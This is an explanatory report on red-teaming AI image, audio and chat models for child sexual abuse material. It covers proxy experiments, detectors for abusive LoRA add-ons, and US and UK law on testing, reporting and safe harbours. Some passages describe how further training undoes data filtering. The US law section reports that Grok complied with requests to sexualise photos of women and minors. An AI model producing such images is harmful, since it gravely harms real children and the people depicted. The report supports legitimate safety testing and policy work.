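If a model needs both depictions of children and adult sexual content to generate CSAM, removing one from its training data should help. Thorn recommends that developers of open models keep depictions of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a developer tries to remove images of children. They used a child wearing glasses as the substitute for CSAM because glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether they look like a child.

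The researchers first compared more than 20 software methods for detecting children in images, using labelled samples. The best one found 93.9% of the images of children in its sample, but it also flagged 35% of the images that showed no child. They used this method to filter two public datasets, then trained image generators from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
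|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Images of children that the filter found | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Share of all images removed | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| Images of children left (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |

Human raters judged whether the outputs showed a child wearing glasses. The filtered models were worse at producing such images, but a user needed at most 12 prompts to have a high probability of success. If "high probability" means 95%, a user who needs 12 prompts has a success rate of about 22% per prompt, since 1 − (1 − 0.22)¹² ≈ 0.95, which is a poor result for a safeguard. The filtered models' images showed children who looked at least six years older than those in the unfiltered models' images, but this makes no legal difference if they still look under eighteen.

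Anyone who can change a model's weights can undo the protection from filtering by training the model further, even if the original filter caught every child. After some extra training on ordinary pictures of children, the filtered models needed about as many prompts as the unfiltered ones. Filtering also made the models worse at lawful tasks, such as producing images of a playground or a young woman. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones.

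Their models were small by commercial standards, which probably made the filter seem more effective than it would be in practice. With a larger dataset, more images of children would get past the same filter, and the model would be better at combining what it had learned.

*Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, the position paper by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), describes a simpler experiment. They trained image generators on 4,000 photographs of celebrities with blond hair and no glasses, plus between 64 and 4,000 photographs of people with glasses and other hair colours. No photograph showed both blond hair and glasses. With 750 photographs of people with glasses, about 0.1% of the generated images showed both. With 1,000, 1.5% did.

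These figures measure propensity, or how often a model combines the features without being steered to. Kale and colleagues also measured capability by steering the model towards the combination, this time with black hair. More than 25% of the outputs combined the features after training on only 250 photographs of glasses, and about 10% did after training on 64. The change of hair colour may explain some of the difference between the two measures, but probably not most of it.

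An abuser will try to get the combination, so whether a model can make it matters more for safety than how often it does so by default. A developer that measures only the default rate will underestimate the danger, perhaps by a factor of a hundred or more.

### Classifying add-ons without making an image

Both of these experiments generate pictures, which is lawful when the pictures show people in glasses. A website that hosts models cannot lawfully use the same approach to test an uploaded model that it suspects was built to produce CSAM. Many people customise open image models with a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that changes some of the model's weights. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation without Generation* that users of one hosting site trained hundreds of thousands of LoRAs in a single month.

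Their method, Gaussian probing, examines what happens inside the model instead. An image generator of this type starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. The researchers attach the add-on to its base model and feed in random noise with no written prompt. At each step they record the activations, which are the numbers passing through the model's internal layers. They then average the activations over all the steps and many samples of noise:

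(1/mT) Σⱼ Σₜ Hₜ(νⱼ)

Here m is the number of noise samples, T is the number of steps, and Hₜ(νⱼ) is the list of activations at step t for noise sample νⱼ. The result is one list of numbers describing how the model behaves with the add-on attached. A simple classifier learns to identify the kind of add-on from this list. The software never converts anything into a picture.

That may not settle the legal question, because the rule on data that a computer can convert into an image might still apply. Near the end of the process, the model's working data may be one conversion away from a finished picture. A hosting site would be wise to ask a lawyer before running the method on a suspect file.

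Suriyakumar and colleagues developed the method on lawful material, including 1,000 add-ons they had trained on innocuous pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography. They then tested it on add-ons built to produce CSAM, which authorised organisations held throughout, as in other custodian tests. The classifier recognised all 18 of these add-ons for one base model, all 34 for another and all 74 for the third.

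The result is impressive, but the samples are small. A detector that missed 15% of such add-ons for the first model would still get a perfect score on 18 of them about one time in 20. For the other two models, the same is true at miss rates of 8% and 4%. The researchers present the result as evidence that the categories can be separated, and do not claim near-perfect detection in practice.

False alarms were uncommon. For two of the base models, the classifier mistook fewer than 1% of innocuous add-ons for CSAM ones. The highest error rate was 4.21%, for the largest model, where computing and security constraints limited the researchers to four noise samples per add-on instead of 512. They describe this as the rate for innocuous add-ons, but their chart's caption suggests that it is the rate for adult ones. The difference matters because some of the adult add-ons may have been trained partly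 on CSAM, in which case the classifier was right to flag them.

Even a low false-alarm rate creates a lot of work for a large site. Suppose, using invented figures, that a site receives 100,000 add-ons and 100 of them are for CSAM. A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag those 100 and another 999 that are innocent. At 4.21%, it would flag about 4,200 innocent ones. Staff could not check the flagged add-ons by generating pictures, so they would have to rely on other evidence, such as the uploader's history.

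In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), Africa, Heine and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute use an add-on's weights to calculate the main direction in which it pushes the model's output, without running the model. They trained 300 add-ons on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults, using apparent age as a proxy, and never used CSAM.

The usual score for such a classifier is the AUROC, which is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. The weights method scored 0.993 at telling the age groups apart, compared with 0.967 for Gaussian probing. On a broader test with seven kinds of subject, Gaussian probing was slightly ahead, and combining the methods worked better than using either alone. The age classifier also correctly made no confident prediction for any of 627 add-ons on unrelated subjects such as birds and textures.

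The most relevant test used 270 add-ons trained on mixtures of adult and child faces, from 10% to 90% children. The classifier's training data included no mixtures, but its child score rose steadily with the share of children (a rank correlation of 0.94). Africa and colleagues take this as evidence that a detector trained on a lawful proxy can generalise towards the dangerous end of the scale.

However, the scale measures only age. None of the add-ons contained sexual material, so the test did not cover add-ons that combine youth with sexual material. The researchers acknowledge that their results do not guarantee success on real CSAM add-ons.

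### Whether the results carry over

The Gaussian probing study comes closest to checking a proxy against real material, since a method that had worked on adult content also worked on CSAM. But the researchers trained the final classifier on labelled examples of CSAM add-ons. They did not test whether a classifier trained only on lawful add-ons caught the illegal ones, which a site relying on a proxy would need to know.

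The researchers also withheld how they found the CSAM add-ons and how anyone verified them. This is a sensible precaution, but it means readers can't rule out that many of the files came from a few makers and that the classifier partly learned those makers' habits. The researchers had found a similar problem with lawful add-ons. People who made adult add-ons tended to choose different training settings from people who made innocuous ones, and a simpler classifier had used those differences to tell the two kinds apart. Gaussian probing relied on them much less.

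There is even less evidence for general-purpose models. Neither Creţu's team nor Kale's could compare the eyeglasses results with a model's real ability to produce CSAM, because that would have required generating CSAM.

Mai and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the age classifier, listed the problem as unsolved in November 2026. They point out that a model may represent real CSAM differently from any proxy, and that offenders may customise models in ways the researchers' substitutes do not imitate. Researchers could then overstate their results or miss important failures. Mai and colleagues want to know under what conditions proxies work, and want authorised organisations to repeat the proxy tests on real material once the new English testing defence is operating.

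A proxy test is likely to give false reassurance if the lawful version is harder for the model than the real one, or if the company guards it more closely. When a product refuses every request for adult nudity, the refusal may come from a filter around the model, and the model itself may still have that ability, which is one of Thorn's two ingredients. A test of a single component would also miss the cases Mai and colleagues describe, in which someone assembles a CSAM generator from several components that are harmless separately.

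The proxy is likely to raise false alarms when a developer has built a safeguard against combining nudity with depictions of children. A generator that allows adult nudity and can also draw children has both capabilities Thorn looks for, even if it reliably refuses to combine them. The proxy neither accounts for that safeguard nor tests it. Glasses may also be too easy a substitute for nudity. They are a small addition to a face and look much the same on everyone, so a model might add them correctly but fail at a change that affects the whole figure.

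One reply is that a developer can justify fixing a model without an accurate failure rate. If the model can depict both ingredients and combines harmless concepts freely, the developer should strengthen its safeguards whether the true rate is 1% or 30%, because waiting for proof would mean waiting until abusers had misused the model.

This is a good argument for acting on a bad proxy result, at least if the fix has little downside. It is less convincing for fixes with large downsides, such as a filter that discards more than a quarter of the training data. The argument also doesn't help the developer decide when the model is safe enough. If a repaired model does better on the eyeglasses test, it may just have become worse at drawing glasses. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that red-teamers are working "with one hand tied behind their backs" and know that their adversaries are not.

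Outsiders can seldom judge how well companies' own proxies work. Kale and colleagues checked the public documentation for 14 widely used image and video generators and found that five had no model card (the standard document describing a model). Only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora video models explicitly discussed CSAM.

### Which tests have a usable proxy

The table covers the main image and audio tests. Its judgements about images are based partly on the experiments above, but those about audio are based mostly on reasoning, because none of the experiments involved audio.

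| Test | Lawful substitute | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Generating an image from text | Adult nudity and ordinary pictures of children, tested separately, plus harmless combinations | Good for finding a danger, poor for ruling one out |
| Screening add-ons | Add-ons trained on adult content or on faces of different ages | Promising, but nobody has shown that a classifier trained only on these catches CSAM add-ons |
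| Altering a photograph of a child | Sexualised edits of a consenting adult's photograph, and harmless edits of a child's | Partial, because it misses safeguards specific to children |
| Recognising an abuse image | Adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children | Poor |
| Answering a child's voice | Synthetic speech, or harmless recordings made with parents' consent | Good, because the test is close to real use |
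| Recognising coercive speech | Threats scripted and recorded by actors | Good, if the scripts are realistic |
| Imitating a child's voice | A child's voice reading harmless text, and sexual speech in an adult voice | Untested |
| Recognising recorded abuse | Acted recordings | Poor |

Recognition is the hardest task to test with lawful pictures. A model may correctly label pornography as sexual and a school photograph as showing children, but a tester cannot tell from this whether it would detect both features in one picture. For instance, the model might classify the person in an abuse image as an adult, an error that neither set of lawful pictures can reveal.

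Developers can reasonably use a consenting adult's photograph to test whether image-editing software can undress people. If it can, they have a strong reason to fix it. If it refuses, they have learned something about how it treats images of adults, and would hope it is at least as strict with images of children.

Combinations of image, text and sound are easier to test, as long as the output the model is meant to refuse is itself lawful. A tester could upload an adult volunteer's photograph and give a spoken instruction that is harmless on its own but not when combined with the picture. Mai and colleagues describe a similar benchmark for video generators, which pairs text and images that are individually benign but likely to produce a harmful video together. Such a test can show whether the model or its filters examine the inputs together, but not whether they would recognise a child in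 a photograph.

Tests of conversations need less substitution. A tester can use a synthetic voice to check how a chatbot responds to a user who sounds twelve. That voice is close to what the chatbot would receive in real use, and the correct response does not depend on anything illegal. The main risk is that synthetic or scripted speech is too orderly. Real children mumble and change the subject, and real offenders seldom begin with an obvious threat.

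Thorn's rule could extend to a model that imitates voices. The developer would check whether the model can sound like a child when reading a weather forecast, and whether it will produce sexual speech in an adult voice. Thorn already advises developers of open models to keep recordings of children out of audio datasets that contain adult sexual content. This advice is based on the assumption that sound models combine concepts much as image models do, which is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from image models and concerns pictures of people wearing glasses.

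Recordings of real abuse have no good substitute. A model that detects acted distress may not detect real distress, or vice versa. A more realistic imitation could itself be illegal to possess under Canadian law.

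## United States law: protection for reporting but not for testing

Federal law does not protect American developers who test their models directly, so they rely on substitutes. A scandal on the social network X drew attention to that gap in January 2026. Users were asking X's chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis or less clothing, and Grok often posted the results publicly. Some were sexualised images of minors, which violated Grok's own usage policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026).

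*The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Reuters counted 102 such requests in ten minutes and that Grok complied with about one in five. Lawfare cites an estimate of 6,700 requests an hour at the peak. According to Stanford CIS, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and its developer, xAI, at first only limited some image requests to paying subscribers. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, later restricted Grok further, according to press coverage listed in *Riana Pfefferkorn*, Stanford HAI's profile of the lawyer who used the scandal to argue for changing the law.

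Newser's *Child Pornography Laws Have a Major Flaw* (2026) summarises the case Pfefferkorn made in the New York Times on January 12. She argued that companies should prevent models from producing these images, which requires rigorous testing, but that the law doesn't adequately distinguish a well-meaning tester from an abuser. She asked Congress to hold hearings and write a safe harbour for responsible testing.

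Grok fits Pfefferkorn's argument poorly, because xAI could lawfully have used photographs of consenting adults to test whether the model would undress people. xAI also had some warning. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that, months earlier, xAI workers had described to Business Insider many user requests for AI-generated CSAM. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees that the law needs to change but doubts that xAI wants a much safer model. A safe harbour helps companies that want to know how their models fail, but it probably does little to make other companies test theirs.

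Companies do have a legal reason to want to know. Section 230, the statute that shields platforms from most claims over what their users post, does not protect them from federal criminal charges, including those for CSAM.

### The two-image defence

Suppose a tester at an American AI company makes 1,000 attempts to get a model to produce CSAM, and four succeed. Several federal statutes protect people who end up with such images, but none was written with testers in mind.

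Section 2252A of title 18, one of the main federal CSAM offences, has a defence for people who possess fewer than three images. They must promptly and in good faith either take reasonable steps to destroy each image, or report the matter to a law enforcement agency and give it access to them. They must not keep the images or let anyone other than the agency see them. The U.S. Code (2001) limits the defence to possession charges, and the more recent U.S. Code's *Title 18, §2252A* keeps the two-image limit. The U.S. Code (2010) contains a parallel defence for obscene depictions of minors.

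This suits someone who receives the material by accident, such as in an email attachment. The tester with four images is already over the limit, and most serious tests would exceed it. If a model fails on 0.5% of attempts, roughly the rate OpenAI published for sexual images in general, a tester has an 8% chance of getting at least three images after 200 attempts and an 88% chance after 1,000.

Even a tester with one image would lose the defence by showing it to a colleague to check the grading. A prosecutor might also charge the tester with receiving the image, an offence that carries at least five years in prison and to which the defence doesn't apply. It is also unclear how a court would count a video when applying the defence, since federal sentencing guidelines count one video as 75 images.

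The same section has a second defence, for images made without using any actual minor. It looks more promising for tests of image generators, but the tester has to prove it, and nobody has settled whether a picture is made "using" the children whose photographs were in the training data. The defence is unavailable if the image shows an identifiable child, and it does not apply to the separate obscenity offence, which does not require the child to exist. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that she had seen the Justice Department use that offence in at least half a dozen cases over wholly virtual AI images.

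### Must a company report its own test output?

Section 2258A (U.S. Code, *Reporting Requirements of Providers*, 2026) requires a provider to report an apparent CSAM offence to NCMEC's CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible after gaining actual knowledge of facts that point to one. A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it has fewer. For later failures, the maximum fines are $1 million and $850,000 respectively.

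Once a test has produced CSAM and somebody at the company knows about it, the company has to decide whether to report itself. A provider can avoid that decision by not testing, and the law will not penalise it, because it has no duty to search for CSAM.

The wording favours reporting, because the duty applies to "any facts or circumstances" from which an offence is apparent, with no exception for the provider's own staff or for safety tests. The provider's report may identify any individual who appears to have broken the law, which here would be the tester.

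On the other side, much of the section concerns customers and subscribers, which suggests that Congress was thinking about what users do. A company might also argue that a wholly virtual image made in a test is no apparent violation. But the wording of section 2252A covers a realistic image, and the company would risk a large fine by relying on a defence that its employee would have to prove. It could not refuse to report on the ground of self-incrimination, because American corporations have no privilege against it. The employee does have that privilege, but the duty to report falls on the company.

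The safest reading is that a provider must report realistic output from its own tests. Companies appear to expect such reports, since the Tech Coalition's reporting template lets them mark material that came from red-teaming.

The reporting duty probably does not cover two groups of cases. The offences that trigger it include section 2252A but not section 1466A, the obscenity offence, so a drawing that nobody could mistake for a photograph may be illegal but not reportable. The duty also applies only to providers, which the chapter defines as companies offering electronic communication or remote computing services. Kale and colleagues treat AI developers in general as having reporting duties, and a company with a public chatbot very probably does. A red-teaming contractor or university laboratory that runs no such service may have no duty to report, but then it also lacks the immunity that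 providers have when they report.

An unmarked test report might send a detective looking for a child who doesn't exist, because NCMEC must make every provider's report available to law enforcement. The CyberTipline form has a "Generative AI" box, but Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that companies tick it for different reasons. Amazon alone filed hundreds of thousands of reports with an AI component in the first half of 2025, and she had wondered for months what the number meant. Stanford's interview study also found that mainstream platforms generally report CSAM without systematically trying to establish whether AI produced it.

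### Immunity for reporting and storage

Section 2258B, in the U.S. Code's *Sexual Exploitation and Other Abuse of Children* (2022), bars civil claims and criminal charges against providers and their employees over their reporting and preservation duties. A provider loses this protection if it engages in intentional misconduct, acts with malice or recklessness, or acts for a purpose unrelated to those duties. It must also limit access to the images to as few employees as possible and permanently destroy them if a law enforcement agency asks.

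The immunity covers what the company does in response to finding an image, but not the creation of the image. In the example, prosecutors could not charge the company for sending the four images to NCMEC, but section 2258B would not stop them from charging the tester with producing the images, and the report might be their best evidence.

The REPORT Act of May 2024 extended how long a provider must preserve what it reported from 90 days to one year. It also made clear that a provider's misconduct removes its protection from criminal charges as well as from civil claims. The Act protects people who report CSAM that shows them as children, along with parents and others who report for them, even if they send a copy of the image. Congress was evidently willing to protect particular groups once somebody had explained why they needed protection.

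The longer retention period is meant to give police time to investigate. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that she and her Stanford colleagues had found investigators struggled because companies deleted the evidence before anyone could follow up on a report.

During the year, the provider has to keep the stored images in a secure location and limit employees' access to what preservation requires, so a red team has no obvious right to use them to retest the provider's model. The provider may share the reported images only with NCMEC and law enforcement, or to respond to legal process, so it cannot send them to an outside expert for grading.

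The Act also lets a provider keep reported material for longer than a year if it does so to reduce or prevent online child sexual exploitation. A developer could argue that improving a model serves that purpose. This is probably its best argument under the existing statutes, but it covers only keeping images the company has already reported, not generating new ones, and the limits on access still apply.

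The rules also make it hard to protect both the tester and the company. Destroying one or two images immediately may give the tester a defence to possession, but it leaves the company with nothing to preserve, and if the company also decides not to report, it risks a fine. Reporting the images to NCMEC protects the company's storage of them, but the tester's defence requires a report to a law enforcement agency, and a court would have to decide whether NCMEC counts as one. The company's lawyers would need to settle the procedure before the test, because there may be no time afterwards.

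### A federal safe harbour and its alternatives

Pfefferkorn told Mithani that the most effective remedy would be a narrow Act of Congress protecting companies that red-team their models for CSAM. She recommends a short bill like the REPORT Act, which passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House on a voice vote. Such an Act could bar state charges and private lawsuits as well as federal prosecutions, as section 2258B already does for reporting.

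The Justice Department could act faster by publishing a "comfort letter". In 2022 it announced that it would not charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Researchers had previously risked prosecution for looking for flaws in other people's software, so some kept quiet about the flaws they found. To qualify as good faith under the 2022 policy, researchers must design their tests to avoid harm and use the results mainly to make the technology safer. Someone who finds a flaw and then demands money from the software's owner doesn't qualify.

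Security researchers and people who test AI models for CSAM both imitate an attacker to help the defender, but the parallel is weaker when it comes to harm. A security researcher can usually demonstrate a flaw on their own machine without hurting anyone, whereas a successful CSAM test leaves the tester with an image that is illegal to possess and may show a real child.

A letter also gives less protection than it seems to, because a later administration can withdraw it. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges for a federal crime, but Congress has set no time limit for felonies under the chapter that contains section 2252A, so a tester who relied on a letter in 2027 could in theory face charges in 2047. Courts sometimes acquit people who reasonably relied on an official's assurance that their conduct was lawful, but a promise not to prosecute isn't quite the same assurance.

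An executive order has the same weakness. President Trump revoked President Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office. One of those orders had led to a government report that noted the legal barriers to red-teaming for CSAM and called for more research on how to do it.

Individual companies could also negotiate private agreements with the department. Pfefferkorn objects that this doesn't scale, that it would favour companies with good Washington lawyers, and that outsiders might never learn what the department had agreed to.

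| Remedy | Federal charges | State charges and private lawsuits | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | Barred | Barred if the Act covers them | Congress |
| Justice Department letter | Unlikely while it lasts | Still possible | The department |
| Executive order | Unlikely while it lasts | Still possible | The president |
| Private agreement | Depends on its terms | Still possible | Depends on its terms |
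| State safe harbour | Still possible | State charges barred in that state, lawsuits only if covered | The state legislature |

In April 2026, OpenAI asked for federal protection for image-based red-teaming done in cooperation with the Justice Department. It also asked states to adopt safe harbours for detecting and reporting exploitation, preserving evidence, conducting safety research and developing protective technology. Under its proposal, the safe harbours would cover only good-faith work and would not shield "negligent, reckless, or unlawful conduct".

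That last exclusion needs careful drafting. If generating CSAM in a test is unlawful, a safe harbour that excludes unlawful conduct would not protect the testers who need it. Legislators would have to list the acts they are permitting, such as generating an image under an approved plan, and exclude everything else. Excluding negligence is also stricter than the rule for providers' reports, which protects companies unless their conduct was worse than negligent.

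NCMEC's president and the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah wrote friendly forewords to OpenAI's document. The forewords are useful political support, but none mentions the safe harbour, and the two attorneys general lead an AI task force that OpenAI co-chairs.

A developer may also not want independent researchers to test its model. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that AI companies often block safety research through their terms of service or suspend researchers who report flaws. It recommends that policymakers prioritise a safe harbour for good-faith research. A company can promise not to suspend or sue a researcher, but it cannot waive the criminal law, so outsiders testing for CSAM would also need protection from the government.

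### Arkansas and other states

A tester can face both state and federal charges over the same image. By August 2025, 45 states had laws covering AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM, according to figures OpenAI cites from the campaign group Enough Abuse. More than half of those laws dated from 2024 or 2025.

Mithani reports that some states, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their laws on possessing CSAM, but Mai and colleagues record no testing exemption in any state. Both may be right, because Mai and colleagues were looking for something comparable to the English scheme, under which the government approves organisations to test, and an exemption from a possession offence is much more limited. Otherwise, Mai and colleagues missed Arkansas in their table.

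In either case the carve-out has limited value. Mithani describes it as applying to possession, so a tester would need to check whether it also covers producing an image or sending it to a colleague. It does not bind federal prosecutors, or prosecutors in another state where the company has a server or an employee.

Texas has a similar-sounding provision, but it protects companies only from civil liability under the state's Responsible AI Governance Act, which forbids AI systems developed solely to produce CSAM. The protection applies when a company discovers a violation through its own testing, including red-teaming. This encourages companies to look for problems, but it does not change the state's criminal laws on CSAM or make it lawful to hold any such material they find.

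### Bills that protect related work

Three bills in the current Congress deal with related problems. The Safe Cloud Storage Act has made the most progress. It would protect cloud companies that store CSAM for police and prosecutors, many of whom have more digital evidence than they can keep on their own machines. BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) lists ten sponsors from both parties. The bill passed the Senate, and as of its last listed action, on May 21, 2026, the House was holding it "at the desk" and had not sent it to a committee.

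The protection would resemble what NCMEC's vendors already have. A cloud company would have to meet similar security conditions and would likewise lose the protection if it were negligent. It would also need a contract with a law enforcement or prosecuting agency, and would have to tell the Justice Department about the contract and normally keep the data in the United States.

This bill could help with custodian testing of the most capable models, since a large cloud company has the hardware that police forces usually lack. But it covers only storing the material and providing access to it for investigations. Checking a commercial chatbot is not an investigation, so Congress would have to add testing as a permitted purpose.

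Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the PROACTIV AI Data Act in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*. Under the bill, NIST would issue voluntary guidance on finding and removing known CSAM from training data, and companies that followed it in good faith would get legal protection. The bill would also fund research on automated detection.

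That protection would make it safer for a developer to screen its data for CSAM. At present, a company that finds CSAM must report it and may worry about having possessed it, but it has nothing to report if it never looks. The bill would not cover tests of the finished model, which may be able to produce CSAM even if the screening worked perfectly.

The third bill, the *Safeguarding AI Features to Ensure Kids' Informed Digital Safety Act* (SAFE KIDS Act), deals most directly with red-teaming but offers testers the least protection. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced it in the U.S. Senate in 2026. It would forbid companies from knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that depicts CSAM or helps users create sexualised depictions of children. Every chatbot provider would have to pay for an independent audit each year. Auditors would test the chatbot's outputs through controlled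 accounts, following red-teaming standards written by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

Section 9(b) provides that compliance with the Act, including its audits, is no defence to any civil or criminal action. An auditor who checked whether a chatbot could produce CSAM, as the bill seems to invite, could therefore commit a federal crime during a required audit. The FTC could avoid this by writing standards that use only lawful substitutes, but the audits would then miss the same things as the tests companies run now.

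The clause has a sensible purpose, because without it a company whose chatbot had harmed a child might cite a clean audit report in its defense. But the bill doesn't distinguish harm caused by the product from the auditor's own conduct during the test. Congress could keep the rule for product harm and still protect the auditor's conduct.

### Impostors and large companies

A safe harbour carries the risk that abusers will claim to be testers. To reduce this risk, Pfefferkorn proposes in her interview with Mithani that it protect only people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it.

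This would stop someone caught with images from claiming to be a researcher after being arrested. It is less effective against people willing to set up a company. Sellers of "nudify" apps, for example, already run businesses with employees and contractors. A safe harbour should therefore also require the company to register its test plan beforehand, restrict access to the results and submit to outside audits. Congress could model these conditions on those it set for NCMEC's vendors.

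Stricter conditions keep out more impostors, but also small developers and academics. Kale and colleagues would give the testing to vetted institutions, which is probably the better arrangement for outsiders. A developer's own team still needs some legal protection, because it has to test early versions of a model that no outsider has seen.

The other common objection is political. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that she had met resistance on Capitol Hill from people who thought making red-teaming safer would help Big Tech, which "ought to be punished, not helped". She finds this odd when policymakers in Washington are otherwise keen to free AI companies from regulation, particularly since no legitimate business depends on generating CSAM.

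The objection has some merit, because companies would gain a legal protection that ordinary people lack and could advertise their testing while keeping the results secret. But the present law puts the risk on the employees who would do the testing, doesn't punish companies for failing to test, and rewards them for knowing less about their models. Congress could ask for something in return for the protection, such as confidential reports to a regulator on what the tests found and what the company fixed. These reports would also partly answer Pixel Envy's doubt about xAI, because the regulator would at least see which companies had chosen not to test.

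A harder problem is that a test can harm a real child, even when the tester acts in good faith. Pfefferkorn explained to Hendrix that federal appeals courts have generally refused First Amendment protection to sexual images altered to show an identifiable child, because such images invade the child's privacy and cause lasting distress even if nobody touched the child. Congress could exclude photographs of real children from any safe harbour and let testers use synthetic faces, but image editors would then go untested on real children's photographs, which were among the pictures that Grok's users uploaded.

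## United Kingdom law: a defence for authorised testers

Parliament has passed something close to the safe harbour that Pfefferkorn wants from Congress. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the government to authorise people to test whether AI systems can produce CSAM, and to give them a defence to offences they might commit while testing. That power came into force on 29 June 2026, but it protects no one until ministers make regulations. As of early December 2026, they did not appear to have published any, even in draft.

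The same Act creates an offence aimed at AI tools built for abuse, which gives testers one more law to worry about.

### The image-generator offence

Section 72 adds section 46A to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator". This is the Act's term for a thing made or adapted for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or in facilitating their creation. A thing can be a program, information in electronic form or a service, so the offence can cover a whole model, a small add-on file that customises one, or a website that runs either. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

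The images can be photorealistic, or they can be "prohibited images" such as cartoons, which English law treats separately. The parallel Scottish offence covers only photographs and images that look like them.

The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that ministers were concerned about offenders who take an off-the-shelf model, train it on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, and sometimes sell the result. The IWF found one anonymous webpage with links to models that imitated 128 named victims. Making images with such a model was already a crime, but owning the model was not.

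If a company commits the offence with a director's consent or connivance, the director is guilty too. The offence also applies to British nationals and British companies acting abroad, so a London firm could not avoid it by moving the work to an overseas office.

The accused can avoid conviction by proving one of several defences. Someone who received a generator without asking for it has a defence to possession if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Someone who possessed or supplied one has a defence if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. The Security Service, the Secret Intelligence Service and GCHQ have a defence for acts done for the purposes of their functions. Ofcom has a defence for its online safety work, and so does anyone it employs or engages and anyone who assists it.

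The defence most useful to developers covers acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime anywhere in the world. It is easier to prove than the older defence for making abuse images, on which the IWF relies, because the accused has to prove only their purpose, not that the act was necessary. A researcher who kept a suspect add-on to build a detector for it would have a fairly good defence without anyone's authorisation.

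But this defence covers only the generator. If the researcher ran the add-on and it produced a picture, they would have made an indecent photograph and would need the older, stricter defence. The law therefore favours methods such as Gaussian probing, which classify an add-on without producing a picture.

Websites that host models also get some protection. A host does not commit the offence by storing a user's file if it did not know the file was a generator, and promptly removed it or disabled access on finding out. It is unclear when a host that screens uploads would "know". One flag from a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless file in 100 is hardly knowledge, but a host that ignored repeated flags on one user's uploads would be in a weaker position.

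### Why a general-purpose model is not automatically a generator

The test under section 46A is whether somebody made or adapted a model to produce CSAM, not whether the model could produce it. Almost any capable image model could do so if someone removed its safeguards. The government's factsheet says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers".

A factsheet does not bind a court, and the statute contains no exemption for developers. The statute's wording still supports the government's reading. A company that trains a model to illustrate magazine articles has not made it for creating abuse images, even if an early version fails its safety tests badly.

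Models that someone has modified are harder cases. Mai and colleagues point out that there have been no prosecutions to use as a guide, and that police may find a generator on a seized computer without any prompts or pictures that show what it was for. They suggest that investigators might measure how readily a model produces abuse images compared with other content, or how much a customised version adds to the original's capabilities. Neither measurement proves intent, and on a suspect model both could involve generating abuse images.

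Tools that testers make themselves can also fall under the offence. Suppose a red team trains an add-on for its company's open model to find out how easily an abuser could customise it. The team has adapted a thing for use in creating CSAM, and its good motive matters only as a defence. A large file of test prompts might also qualify as an image-generator, since it is information in electronic form written to get abuse images out of a model. But a court might well decide that Parliament did not mean the term to cover a list of prompts. The crime-prevention defence would probably help in both cases, but the team would have to prove it.

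### What section 111 permits

Section 111 lets the Secretary of State (in practice probably the Home Secretary) make regulations that provide defences for people authorised to carry out "technology testing activities". These are activities done in the course of testing a technology, or in connection with that testing. The purpose must be either to investigate whether somebody may have made or adapted the technology for creating prohibited material, or to test whether it may be used to create or help create such material.

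The second purpose is the one that matters to AI developers, because it covers general-purpose models not built for abuse. Prohibited material means anything that could give rise to an offence listed in section 112, so it includes some text and sound as well as pictures.

The Act settles surprisingly little else.

| Question | What the Act fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who may test | Only people the Secretary of State authorises | Who qualifies and how they apply |
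| What they may do | Test whether technology can create prohibited material, or was made to | Whether some tests remain off limits |
| Which offences | The list in section 112 | Which listed offences get a defence, and on what terms |
| Conditions | The government may impose them | All of their content |
| Ending permission | The regulations may provide for variation, suspension and withdrawal | The grounds, and any right of appeal |
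| Breach of conditions | A new offence may carry a fine but not prison | Whether to create one, and whether the tester also loses the defence |
| Fees | The government may recover its costs | The amount |

The Act does not say what sort of organisation can apply. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (Home Office, November 2025) says the Secretary of State could authorise people inside government departments. Ministers have also mentioned technology companies and child-safety charities. Nothing in the Act excludes a university or a one-person consultancy, so the regulations or the officials applying them will have to keep out impostors.

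Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations in draft, but they will not vote on individual authorisations, which the memorandum calls "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". The government argues that it must be able to approve new testers quickly and that the conditions will be technical. Both points are fair, but the conditions will also set how many abuse images a company may create and how long it may keep them. Parliament might reasonably want to know those limits before it approves the regulations.

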